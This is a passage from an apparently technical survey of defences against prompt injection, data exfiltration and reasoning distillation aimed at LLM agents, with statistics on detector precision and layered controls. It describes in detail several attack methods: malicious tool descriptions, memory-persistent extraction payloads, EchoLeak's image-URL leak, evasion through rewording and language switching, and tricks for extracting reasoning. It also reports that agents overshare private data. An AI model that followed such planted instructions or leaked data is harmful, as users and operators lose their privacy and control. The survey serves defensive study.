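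Four detectors that checked tools' names and descriptions missed 97% to 100% of the malicious tools and wrongly flagged at most 2% of the harmless ones. The malicious descriptions read like normal documentation and contained no explicit command to steal anything. One of the four, MCPScan, can also analyse a tool's code, but the test tools contained only placeholder code that did nothing malicious, so the experiment didn't measure what code analysis could add.

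Models trained to resist injected instructions chose malicious tools less often but were worse at using legitimate ones. When the target was the user's request, Llama-3-8B, an older open model, chose the malicious tool in 43% of tasks, while two versions with this training chose it in 8% and 10%. The average score for the quality of their arguments also fell, from 3.6 out of 10 to 2.8 and 2.6.

Jia and colleagues suggest checking tool-call arguments for sensitive context, but they did not test this, and they warn that legitimate tools often need context too. An operator could start by reviewing the input fields each tool defines. A weather tool needs a place and a date, so a field for the whole conversation is suspicious even before anyone uses it, though the same field would be normal in a translation tool.

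### Oversharing without an attacker

Private data in an argument doesn't prove an attack, because agents also overshare by accident. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, which first appeared in March, give the example of a user who asks an agent to email a payment date and amount to an auditor. The tool that reads the file returns the whole record, and the agent sends the auditor the card number and security code too. They define the over-exposed data as

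E = S \ (R ∪ N)

S is the private data the agent sends to a third party, R is the data the user asked it to send, and N is any other data the task requires. E is the data in S that is in neither R nor N.

AgentRaft is an audit that developers run before release, and it looks for this leftover data in four steps:

1. It maps which tools can pass data to which others, and lists the paths that lead from private data to a third party.
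2. It writes realistic requests that should send the agent along each path, and records which fields each request authorises.
3. It runs the requests and follows the remaining fields through the agent's logs, using a language model to recognise them if the agent has reworded them.
4. Three language models vote on whether the task would fail without each of those fields.

In one test with 168 over-exposed fields, the individual models missed between 16 and 22 each, while their majority vote missed 3. It would have missed about 6 if the models' misses had been independent. This is better than Yang's results for language model judges, which tended to miss the same cases, but the numbers are small. On four purpose-built agents, AgentRaft reported 319 paths as oversharing, and manual reviewers confirmed 295. Lin and colleagues did not measure how many oversharing paths the whole audit missed.

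They then audited five existing agents, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In 759 (32%) of the 2,337 tests where the agent followed the intended path, it exposed data that the third party didn't need. In runs with a leak, about four-fifths of the fields the agent sent were unnecessary. The share of individual requests that led to oversharing ranged from 12% for Claude Code to 34% for Codex. All five agents ran on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the results compare the software around the model, and the products may behave differently with their usual models.

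These results make it harder to use unnecessary private data as a sign of attack. Across the five agents, 26% of the requests that followed the intended path led to oversharing, and none of them involved an attacker. The rate for all requests would be lower, because Lin and colleagues tested only paths that sent data to someone else. But a check that treated every overshared field as theft would still raise many false alarms. The check could instead remove the extra fields and let the call go ahead, which would protect the user whether or not there was an attack. Developers can also fix the cause by having the file tool return only the fields the task needs.

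### Taking data from behind tools and from memory

Stolen data can also travel from a tool into the conversation. In an August study of the data behind tools by Zang and colleagues, the attacker poses as a normal user, picks out names and details from each answer, and builds the next question around them. The agent is more likely to keep specific details when it shortens the question into a search term, so each search tends to reach new records. The tool-call arguments contain nothing private that the attacker doesn't already know.

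The researchers tested several defences on stores of 200 records, with 200 questions per store. Without a defence, the attack recovered 82% of a medical store, 59% of a collection of marketing emails and 74% of a legal store. A keyword filter reduced the first two figures only to 77% and 58%. Instructing the agent to refuse extraction requests lowered all three, to 58%, 42% and 63%. An intent judge based on GPT-5.1 and a filter for answers that copied the records' wording reduced the losses but did not stop them. Adding random noise to the retrieval step also helped, but it works only for RAG tools and can worsen answers to honest users.

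None of these defences used the log of tool calls, which shows the operator which records each question retrieved. A comparison with ordinary use suggests that the log could help detect attacks. Two hundred expert-level medical questions from a public exam collection retrieved 41% of the medical store, and 1,000 retrieved 53%, while the attack retrieved 82% with 200. An alarm set at 60% would have caught the attack without flagging the exam questions, but the attacker would already have had that much of the store.

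Permissions set a firmer limit, since the attack can't recover records that the user's account isn't allowed to read. Many tools don't appear to have such permissions. Zang and colleagues examined the documentation of 4,626 tools that return information, and for 56% of them it described no permissions for individual records, fields or users. Documentation can leave things out, so they also inspected the code of 735 plugins for Dify, a platform for building agents, and found no such permissions in 76%.

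In the July study by Gao and colleagues, the user is the victim and the attacker supplies a tool, so keeping each user's memories separate doesn't help. The tool's first reply tells the agent to include retrieved memories in its next calls, and this instruction stays in the agent's short-term memory. Each later reply contains only a topic, and the agent retrieves memories about that topic and sends them to the tool. Separating the instruction from the topics makes retrieval more precise, so the attack reaches new memories faster.

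With 200 uses of the malicious tool, the attack extracted 80.0% of 200 stored records from an agent based on GPT-5 mini. With 20 uses it extracted 47.0%, helped by payloads that restarted the theft during the user's later questions. In the 200-use test, users still received a correct answer to their original question 61.5% of the time, so someone reading only the conversation would have missed much of the theft. Three earlier attacks, adapted for comparison, always ended in an error.

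Gao and colleagues tested two defences against the longer attack. The attack still extracted 54.0% of the records when another model screened the tool's replies for injected instructions, and 32.5% when the system prompt told the agent not to send private data. They recommend enforcing limits outside the model, by sorting memories according to sensitivity and giving each tool only the kinds of memory it needs, but they did not test this.

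Inspecting the tool calls would have revealed plenty of evidence, such as a weather tool receiving medical notes five times in a row. But checking one session at a time might not be enough. In another test, the user invoked the malicious tool only once, and the attack left a note in long-term memory. Everyday questions in later sessions brought the note back and restarted the theft. After 200 such questions, the attacker had 76.5% of the records.

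### Actions that bypass the check

All these methods need a tool call to inspect, and data can leave without one. The best-known case in a deployed product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot disclosed in June 2025 by Aim Security, the security company that found it. An attacker could email an employee instructions for Copilot that were worded as if for a human reader, so Microsoft's injection detector missed them. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents and follow the instructions. It would then put private data into the address of an image in its answer, and the employee's browser would send the data out when it loaded the image.

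The employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft restricted which servers could supply images, but the approved servers included Microsoft services that could forward a request to an outside address. Microsoft rated EchoLeak critical, fixed it on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers. The leak from Claude a year later shows that the wider problem remains. According to Toyoda and colleagues, Microsoft now has two products that check tool calls for companies that run agents. Foundry applies guardrails to tool calls and responses, and Agent 365 sends calls through a gateway that enforces the company's policy. Checking tool calls alone would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the browser sent the data.

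Toyoda and colleagues examined this gap more generally in November. They listed 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect, including tool calls, direct network connections and programs that keep running after a task ends. They then worked out which routes a control could check from different positions. The table covers four of the eight arrangements they analysed.

| Position of the control | Routes it can always check, of 15 | What it can read |
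|---|---:|---|
| Gateway for tool calls sent over the web protocol HTTP | 1 | The full content of each call |
| Gateway that also carries calls to tools on the same machine | 3 | The full content of each call |
| The agent software's own permission check | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| The core of the operating system (the kernel) | 13 | File names and network destinations, but not the content sent |

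A few more routes depend on how the operator sets up the system. The counts come mostly from analysis, since the researchers ran only four of the 15 routes. They replayed 15 fixed actions and recorded what happened with a separate kernel monitor. An agent with both its own permission check and a gateway checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, including file writes and direct network connections, took effect unchecked.

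ActPlane, a control that works in the kernel, checked seven of the eight actions that the other set-up missed, but none of the tool calls. Together the two would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, although Toyoda and colleagues did not run them as a pair. An action counted as checked if it passed a point where a control could evaluate it, so a control with a bad policy could check every action and still allow a theft.

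Operators can also close a route that they can't inspect. When the researchers blocked direct network access, both direct connections in their test failed, and no detector had to judge them. The same block would force the email assistant's web requests through a gateway that reads the full address.

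## How far can published detection rates be trusted?

A published detection rate shows how one detector performed on one collection of attacks, but operators have to predict how many attacks the detector will miss in live traffic to their application, and how many of its alarms will be real. Those numbers depend on how rare attacks are, how closely the test resembled that traffic, and whether attackers adapt to the detector.

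### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose the support assistant receives one million requests, 100 of them attacks. A detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 95 attacks and 9,999 legitimate requests, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. Even with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector raises about 1,000 false alarms along with the 95 real ones.

The share of alarms that are real is called precision. Let π be the prevalence of attacks (their share of all requests), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. The detector correctly flags a share π*d* of all requests and wrongly flags (1 − π)*f*. By Bayes' rule,

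precision = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

In the first example, this gives 0.94%. Dividing true alarms by false ones separates what the detector contributes from what the traffic does:

true alarms / false alarms = π/(1 − π) × *d*/*f*

The first factor, the odds of an attack, is 1/9,999, and the second, the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, is 95. For half the alarms to be real, the second factor would have to be 9,999, which means a false-positive rate of about one in 10,500. Catching the five missed attacks would only raise the second factor from 95 to 100.

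If half of a test set consists of attacks, the first factor is 1, and the same detector has a precision of 99% and an accuracy of 97%. Accuracy is also misleading in real traffic, because a program that never raised an alarm would classify 99.99% of the million requests correctly, compared with 99.0% for the detector.

Developers can lower a detector's false-positive rate by raising its threshold, but it then catches fewer attacks. *PromptShield* (2025) tested the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard on a new collection of prompts. At the default threshold, Prompt Guard caught 22.8% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 2.9%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 12.8%, whereas Meta had reported 71% on its own test data.

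The false-positive rate also depends on which legitimate requests the tester chooses. *PIDS-Bench* describes a detector with an F1 score above 0.98 that still flagged about a third of the harmless, security-related prompts taken from public collections. None of three detectors the researchers had trained could, at any threshold, reach an F1 score of 0.95 while flagging at most 10% of these prompts. Training on additional harmless examples nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts built for the benchmark, but not on prompts from other sources. The test concentrated on difficult prompts, so ordinary customers would probably cause fewer false alarms.

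### An audit of detectors for hijacked agents

An agent is hijacked when it follows planted instructions instead of its user's. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (October 2026) examined eleven published evaluations of systems that look for hijacking in agents' tool calls in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. In test sets that included harmless sessions, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. No evaluation varied that share, six reported no test on a second benchmark or source of data, and only one used adaptive attackers. The researchers didn't search systematically, so they may have missed some evaluations.

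The researchers then ran their own tests on two benchmarks. AgentDrift contains 12,536 synthetic agent sessions, and the AgentDojo set 2,686 recorded sessions of commercial models from 2024 and early 2025. They trained five detectors on AgentDrift and set each threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a prompt Meta released for having a language model judge whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal the user didn't set.

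The ranking scores in the table show how often a detector rates a hijacked session as more suspicious than a harmless one. Random guessing would score 50%.

| What the detector uses | Ranking on AgentDrift | Precision if 2% of sessions are attacks | Ranking in a new domain with only new tools | Ranking on AgentDojo |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ten measures of behaviour, such as session length | 83.0% | 5.4% | 79.2–89.6% | 48.2% |
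| The same, plus how often each tool appears | 87.9% | 7.6% | 73.9–86.2% | 47.3% |
| The same ten measures, plus the order of tools | 93.6% | 23.8% | 63.9–73.6% | 51.3% |
| Embeddings of each step | 99.8% | Over 90% | 90.4–95.9% | 48.1% |
| Words in the full record | 99.9% | 100% | 98.0–99.6% | 52.0% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 85.6% | 7.3% | 82.9–92.5% | 93.0% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 81.7% | 5.4% | Not reported | 93.4% |

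The precision for step embeddings follows from that detector's two error rates.

A detector with a good ranking score can still raise many false alarms. The detector that counts tools ranked sessions correctly 87.9% of the time, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise 12 false alarms for every true one. If 0.1% were attacks, only 0.4% of its alarms would be real.

Its precision also depended on which harmless sessions were used in the test. At a prevalence of 2%, it was 11.7% with ordinary harmless sessions and 3.9% with only "hard negatives", harmless sessions that resemble attacks. The word-based detector's perfect precision in the table is also uncertain. It flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, but a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.4% could do the same by chance, and its precision could be as low as 77%.

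To test how the trained detectors handle unfamiliar tools, Abbasi and colleagues gradually hid tool names from them. With every name visible, the detector that used the order of tools did best of the first three in the table, and the one that used only behaviour did worst. The ranking began to reverse when about half the tool calls involved unknown tools. With every name hidden, the behaviour detector scored 83.0%, the tool counter 78.7% and the order-based detector 67.4%. The order-based detector's false-positive rate also rose from 4.5% to 73.7%.

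The order-based detector represents every unknown tool by the same set of numbers. No unknown tools appeared in training, so the detector never learned useful values for them, and harmless sessions that included them looked suspicious. Randomly replacing some tool names with the "unknown" entry during training largely fixed this. The false-positive rate then stayed between 5% and 7%, however many names were hidden.

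Step embeddings worked better with new tools because a pretrained language model can represent an unfamiliar name without further training. The detector that used them still ranked sessions well in new domains, but its threshold no longer worked. In one domain its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 10.6%, and in another its detection rate fell to 34.5%. Operators therefore have to check a threshold on their own traffic even if the ranking score is good.

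None of the five trained detectors did better than chance on AgentDojo. When the researchers trained the same designs on AgentDojo, they scored 74.1% to 99.6% on new AgentDojo tasks, so hijacked and harmless sessions differed in ways a detector could learn. At least some of those differences came from how the benchmarks were made. In the AgentDrift training data, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary harmless sessions but under 5% of hijacked ones. In AgentDojo, one of five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of hijacked sessions and in no harmless ones.

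The behaviour measures relied heavily on the length of tool results, which an attacker can change by planting more text. When the researchers lengthened the planted text, the tool counter's detection rate fell from 77.1% to 3.3%. They didn't check whether the longer attacks would still hijack an agent.

AlignmentCheck was the only detector that worked on both benchmarks. It compares the agent's actions with the user's request and never reads the tool results that contain the attacker's text, which may explain its success. However, Meta had evaluated its prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it there. With Llama, it flagged 90.0% of hijacked AgentDojo sessions and 17.3% of harmless ones, so at a prevalence of 2%, fewer than one alarm in ten would be real. With Claude, precision was 32.0% on AgentDojo but 5.4% on AgentDrift.

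### When the test resembles the training data

Released prompt-injection detectors have the same difficulty with new material. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen of them on the tool results that an agent would read. Liu first replayed the correct tool calls for each task, which produced results known to be harmless, then planted attacks in the data, replayed the same calls and labelled every result that changed as an attack.

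At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks in BIPIA, a collection of attacks hidden in emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 BIPIA examples, which had the same format as the BIPIA attacks in Liu's test but didn't include them.

PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks in another collection, InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed the attacks inside tool results, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those it had been trained on and 55.8% of the others. Training on an attack's wording therefore didn't help when the surrounding text was new. Horizon-Labs' detector did best on both agent benchmarks, catching 82.2% and 100% of attacks. Its developers had trained it on documents and tool results with planted instructions, and Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the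 training sources.

False-positive rates were more predictable. Detectors that flagged many harmless results on one agent benchmark usually did so on the other, so a company can learn a lot by running a detector on harmless results from its own tools. The company should also count interrupted tasks, because false positives accumulate over a session. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless AgentDojo results, which would have stopped 59.8% of tasks.

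If a collection of prompts contains only attacks, a detector can label every prompt in it correctly just by recognising the collection. Developers can test for this problem by leaving a whole collection out of training and then testing the detector on it. When Fomin did this with probes on four language models, the probes' ranking scores were 8.0 to 16.5 points lower than in standard tests. A separate classifier could tell which collection a prompt came from 96.6% of the time.

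### Attackers who respond to the defence

All the detection rates above come from fixed attacks. An adaptive attacker changes the attack after learning about the defence or seeing how it responds. A single round of paraphrasing already got past most of Maiorano's keyword filter, and an adaptive attacker can keep revising after every failure.

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, March 2025) tested eight defences on 100 cases. The attacker had full access to the agent and the defence, and the attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence. ProtectAI's detector caught 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the adapted ones against one agent and 10% against the other. Both agents used small open models that are now old.

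*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a larger evaluation, followed in October. It tested 12 defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose an automated attack suited to each defence and also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. The automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Of the four detectors, three missed over 90% of attacks and PIGuard missed 71%. On a selected set of cases, automated search succeeded in 69% and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

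*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tests something closer to data extraction. An AI attacker tried to obtain secrets from nine protected set-ups, revising its approach over hundreds of rounds. In more than 20,000 attacks, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. An output filter in the application's own code let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This is good evidence that such filters protect passwords and other fixed secrets, but not that they protect data a model can paraphrase.

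A low attack success rate may reflect a weak attacker. Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 96% of cases against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions. In *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), attacks on a version of that model succeeded in only 12.5% of 40 tasks, but a small model wrote the attacks and had at most about 250 attempts per task. The difference isn't all due to the attacker, since attacks on the unprotected version of the target succeeded only 17.5% of the time.

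Defenders can reply that these tests give the attacker unrealistic advantages. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with ample computing power, and their automated attack on the detectors received each detector's confidence score after every attempt. A customer attacking a real product would usually see only a refusal, would pay for each attempt, and might lose the account.

Bans can make a large difference. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, gets the account banned with probability *b*, and otherwise changes nothing. The chance of success before a ban is

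*s* / (*s* + *b*)

If *s* is 1% and *b* is 20%, about one account in 21 succeeds before it is banned. Without bans, the same attacker would eventually succeed. Bans would therefore stop many casual attackers, and Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks.

The reply is weaker against a well-funded attacker. The operators of the distillation campaigns had thousands of accounts, so needing 21 would not stop them. Someone who plants instructions in a web page has no account to ban, and if the application uses a detector that anyone can download, they can test attacks on their own copy first. Limited feedback doesn't guarantee safety either, because human participants in the study by Nasr and colleagues succeeded with little information about the target. A success rate under adaptive attack is best read as an estimate of what a determined attacker could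 achieve, not the share of everyday attacks that will succeed.

### One attack counted thousands of times

A test set of 10,000 attacks may use far fewer techniques. If 9,000 of the attacks are rewordings of one technique, a detector that recognises only that technique scores 90%. Anyone who compared only the wording would still think the test set was varied.

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) reported evidence that automated attack tools produce this kind of repetition. The underlying paper, by He, Wang and colleagues, studies attacks collected to train agents, but developers could use the same tools to build a test set. The researchers ran two tools, *PISmith* (2026) and the earlier RL-Hammer, against a small open model on 560 tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39%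 and collected 4,282.

The researchers then trained two copies of the model, each to resist the attacks in one collection, and tested both with three new kinds of attack. In the worst case, attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection and on 11 against the other. The larger collection also produced the weaker defence in two of three further comparisons, which used a different model or training method. The samples are small, and according to Zorz the researchers had chosen tasks on which simple attacks already worked.

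To find out whether the tools were repeating themselves, He, Wang and colleagues compared techniques instead of wording:

1. A language model described how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
2. Software converted the descriptions into embeddings and found a small set of recurring techniques that could be combined to reproduce them.
3. Another language model rated how fully those techniques explained a separate set of attacks, on a scale converted to run from 0 to 1.

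If a tool kept finding new techniques, the score should have risen as its collection grew. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on one model and 0.35 on another, while PISmith's stalled or fell after the early rounds. Both tools have settings meant to encourage variety, but these reward differences in wording, which a tool can produce without changing the technique.

The researchers then built a tool that earns an extra reward for successful attacks that use a new technique. Its scores reached about 0.60 and 0.77, and training on its attacks gave the lowest worst-case success rate in all four comparisons. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the new tool's collections of attacks were also larger.

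Repetition also makes a detection rate look more precise than it is. Suppose a test set has *n* attacks, with *m* versions of each technique, and the results for two versions of one technique have a correlation of ρ. The test is then only as informative as one with

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent attacks. With 1,000 attacks, 200 versions of each technique and a correlation of 0.5, that is about ten. A measured detection rate of 90% would have a margin of error of about 2 points with 1,000 independent attacks, but about 19 points with ten. Removing near-identical wording wouldn't solve this, so a tester should group attacks by technique and report the detection rate for each group.

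### What a credible report states

A claimed false-positive rate needs to be tested on enough legitimate requests. If a detector flags none of *n* independent legitimate requests, its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Supporting a claim of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 requests with no false alarms. Supporting the rate of one in 10,500 from the first example would take more than 30,000.

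The table lists what an operator needs in order to judge a published result.

| Subject | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Attack prevalence | The share of attacks in the test, and the precision at realistic shares such as 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% |
| Detection at a low false-positive rate | The detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, with a threshold chosen before the test; the number and kinds of legitimate requests |
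| Unseen attacks and tools | Results on collections and techniques left out of training; the share of tool calls that involve new tools |
| Languages | Detection and false-positive rates for each language, with messages by native speakers |
| Adaptive tests | What the attacker knew, what feedback it received, how many attempts it had, and whether it obtained the data or only got past the detector |
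| Delay | When the detector decides, and how much data has left by then |

A detection rate can include attacks that were detected too late to prevent. Abbasi and colleagues scored each session after it had ended, so their detection rates measure only the share of hijackings that an operator would discover afterwards.

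## How are the detectors combined, and what do they cost legitimate users?

Running every detector on every request would be slow and expensive, and each would add false alarms, so operators usually arrange them in layers. Fast checks run on every request, slower judges examine what the fast checks flag, and other software gathers evidence about sessions and accounts in the background.

### Cheap checks first

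Suppose a small classifier screens every request and passes a share *q* of them to a prompted judge. If the classifier costs *c*₁ per request and the judge costs *c*₂, the average cost per request is

*c*₁ + *q* × *c*₂

The software raises an alarm only if both flag the request, so the combined error rates are products:

detection rate = *d*₁ × *d*₂

false-positive rate = *f*₁ × *f*₂

Here *d*₁ and *f*₁ are the classifier's rates on all traffic, and *d*₂ and *f*₂ are the judge's rates on the requests that reach it.

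Suppose the support assistant receives 10,000 requests in a day, 100 of them attacks. The classifier flags 95% of the attacks and 5% of the legitimate requests, so it sends 95 attacks and 495 legitimate requests to the judge. If the judge confirms 80% of those attacks and 2% of those legitimate requests, the operator gets 76 true alarms and about ten false ones. If the judge costs 100 times as much per request as the classifier, using both this way costs about 7% as much as judging every request.

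Many false alarms from the classifier are tolerable, because most of them add only a little computation. Its misses matter more, because the judge never receives those attacks. In this example the classifier misses five attacks, so even a perfect judge couldn't raise the detection rate above 95%.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a deployed filter of this kind, though it detects dangerous content such as weapons instructions rather than extraction. The previous filter added 23.7% to computing costs and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. Engineers then built a classifier that reads each answer together with its request. It more than halved successful jailbreaks in human tests but needed 50% more computation. To reduce the computation, they placed a probe that reads the model's internal activity in front of the classifier. The final system adds about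 1% to computing costs, and it refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic.

Session and account checks can run after the assistant has replied, so they don't delay users. They can't retract an answer already sent, but they can change how the application handles the next request. For example, it might send every message from a suspicious account to the judge, whatever the classifier's score.

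### One alarm or several

An operator with several detectors also has to decide how many must agree before the application acts. If *n* detectors each flag a request with probability *r*, independently of one another, the chance that at least *k* of them flag it is

Σ C(*n*, *j*) *r*ʲ (1 − *r*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *n*

C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* detectors from *n*. Setting *r* to the detection rate gives the combined detection rate, and setting it to the false-positive rate gives the combined false-positive rate. The table applies the formula to the same day's traffic, with three detectors that each catch 80% of attacks and wrongly flag 1% of legitimate requests.

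| Rule | Attacks caught, of 100 | False alarms, from 9,900 legitimate requests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any one detector | 99 | 294 |
| At least two | 90 | 3 |
| All three | 51 | About one every 100 days |

Real detectors tend to make the same mistakes, which makes the three rules perform more alike, so requiring two alarms is probably less advantageous in practice than it looks here. Voting also assumes that every detector can catch the attack. When someone plants instructions in an email, the tool-call check may be the only detector with any evidence, and a rule that requires two alarms would miss the theft.

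It is better to group detectors by the evidence they use, take a vote within each group, and act if any group raises an alarm. Three judges of the user's message, for example, would form one group. If five groups each have a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the combined rate is at most 0.5%, whether or not their errors are independent.

### Matching the response to the evidence

Blocking is only one possible response to an alarm. The alternatives differ in how much they hinder an attacker and how much they inconvenience an honest user.

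| Response | Effect on an attack | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Log the request | None at first, but investigators can use the record later | Storage and some loss of privacy |
| Slow the account down | Delays a sweep; does nothing against a single message | Waiting |
| Ask for confirmation | Can stop a planted instruction, because the user is honest; useless if the user is the attacker | An interruption |
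| Block the request | Stops one answer or action; the attacker can try again | A lost answer |
| Ban the account | Forces the attacker to find another account | Loss of the service |

An operator can act on weaker evidence when the response does less harm to legitimate users. If asking for confirmation does a tenth as much harm as blocking and stops the attack just as reliably, the threshold for acting falls from the 5% calculated earlier for blocking to about 0.5%. A ban needs much stronger evidence, usually several alarms over time or a link to accounts the operator has already banned.

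### Four attacks on the support assistant

Suppose the company protects its assistant as follows:

- Each account can send ten requests at once, then one a minute, up to 100 a day.
- A small classifier checks every message and sends suspicious ones to a prompted judge.
- An output check holds each answer back and blocks it if it copies long stretches of protected text.
- Software counts the different passages that each account retrieves, and suspends the account's access at 200 in a day or 1,000 in 30 days.
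- The email tool asks the user for confirmation before it writes to an unfamiliar address.

As in the earlier example, the knowledge base holds 10,000 passages and each query returns five at random.

In a **bulk sweep**, the attacker's first message tells the assistant to repeat everything it has retrieved. The classifier and the judge should catch this command before anything leaks. If the attacker finds a wording that gets past them, the output check should block the first answer. But the attacker may tell the model to change the spacing of its answers, which defeated two such checks in the SECRET experiments. The passage count is then the first layer to fire. It reaches 200 after about 41 requests, or half an hour, when 2% of the store has leaked. If the count only sends an alert that somebody reads the next morning, the attacker can use the full 100 requests and extract almost 5% of the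 store.

An **explicit request in another language** might ask, in Swahili, for the staff refund rules. A large multilingual judge would probably recognise it, but the small classifier may not handle Swahili well, in which case the judge never receives the message. The answer is also in Swahili, so the output check doesn't match it to the English rules. The attacker gets the rules in one reply, before any session evidence exists. The company could close this gap by sending every message in a language the classifier handles poorly straight to the judge. This would slightly delay each answer to Swahili speakers but wouldn't affect French customers.

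An attacker who asks a **slow series of ordinary questions**, 20 a day, triggers neither the judge nor the output check. The 30-day passage count is the first detector to fire, on the eleventh day, when the account has retrieved 10% of the store. The attacker has seen somewhat less than 10%, because ordinary answers leave out some of the retrieved material. At five questions a day, the account would retrieve about 720 passages in any 30 days, too few to trigger the count. Retrieving half the store at that pace would take about nine months. Legitimate users can also have high counts, so someone should review the account before the company bans it.

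The fourth attack is a **planted instruction** in the courier's email described earlier, which an employee asks the assistant to summarise. This time the hidden text is an instruction to email the supplier's contract prices to a stranger. The email tool's check fires first, when the model proposes the unfamiliar recipient. By then the model has read the contract, but nothing has left the company. If the check only logged the call, the stranger would receive all the prices. Confirmation also depends on the employee's attention, and someone who approves 30 such messages a day may approve this one as well.

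### Anthropic's limits on access to reasoning

The fullest public accounts of layered defences come from providers trying to protect their models' reasoning from distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new measures have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%.

One measure blocks a particular trick. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a support page for developers, explains how the trick worked:

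1. Claude writes out its reasoning, and the API returns it to the developer's software in an encrypted block.
2. The software sends the block back with the next message, so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning.
3. A distiller edits the messages that came before the block, and the edited conversation leads Claude to print the decrypted reasoning.

The API now checks that each reasoning block arrives with the system prompt, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the API returns an error, or removes the block if the developer has chosen that. On several models, the check applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic found the most abuse among new accounts. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to all accounts. These two models and two smaller ones also accept a block only from the account that created it or a linked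 account, so a distiller can't move stolen transcripts to a new account after a ban.

The other measures rely on detection. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese financial news report by 许, describes a two-stage classifier that looks for attempts to extract reasoning, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. The classifier has caught requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language or write it between special tags. Accounts that keep trying get tighter usage limits and pay for some blocked requests. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after their attacks began.

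Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Anthropic's more precise description of the 90 to 99% figure, which refers to "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" rather than a detection rate. A distiller could therefore still collect many ordinary answers without affecting the figure. The figure also combines the effects of prevention, classifiers and bans, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

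The estimate is also Anthropic's own, and the company can only count extraction that it recognises. If the new defences pushed some attackers towards methods that Anthropic can't yet recognise, the true reduction would be smaller. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) notes that Anthropic hasn't yet faced a highly sophisticated, persistent attempt to defeat the full set of defences, and doesn't know how long the reduction will last. Anthropic also warns that some distillers may have moved to other companies' models, and urges other developers to adopt similar defences.

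### OpenAI's extraction tests

OpenAI announced its defences on 20 November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, after the July campaign in which attackers moved encrypted reasoning into new conversations. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), describes the layers of defence in detail.

OpenAI trains its models on attacks that worked in the past, so that they refuse attempts to extract their reasoning but still answer ordinary requests for an explanation. One classifier examines the input, and another checks the output for leaked reasoning. The second classifier also scans tool-call arguments, because an attacker might get the model to copy its reasoning into a search query instead of the answer. Like Anthropic, OpenAI now binds reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If someone edits an earlier message, the API discards the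 reasoning that came after it. OpenAI also stops older models with weaker protection from reading newer models' reasoning.

Separately, investigators look for coordinated accounts and ban them in groups. They take action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

OpenAI's internal tests used six AI attackers that could see only what an outside user sees and could change tactics after each response. The table shows how often they succeeded on average.

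| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, with its original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra, with the new defences |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reasoning from an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning about the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

These are success rates for simulated attacks, so they aren't comparable with Anthropic's estimate of what real distillers collected. An attack fails if the model refuses, a classifier blocks it, or the API has discarded the reasoning, but only the classifier's block counts as detection in the usual sense.

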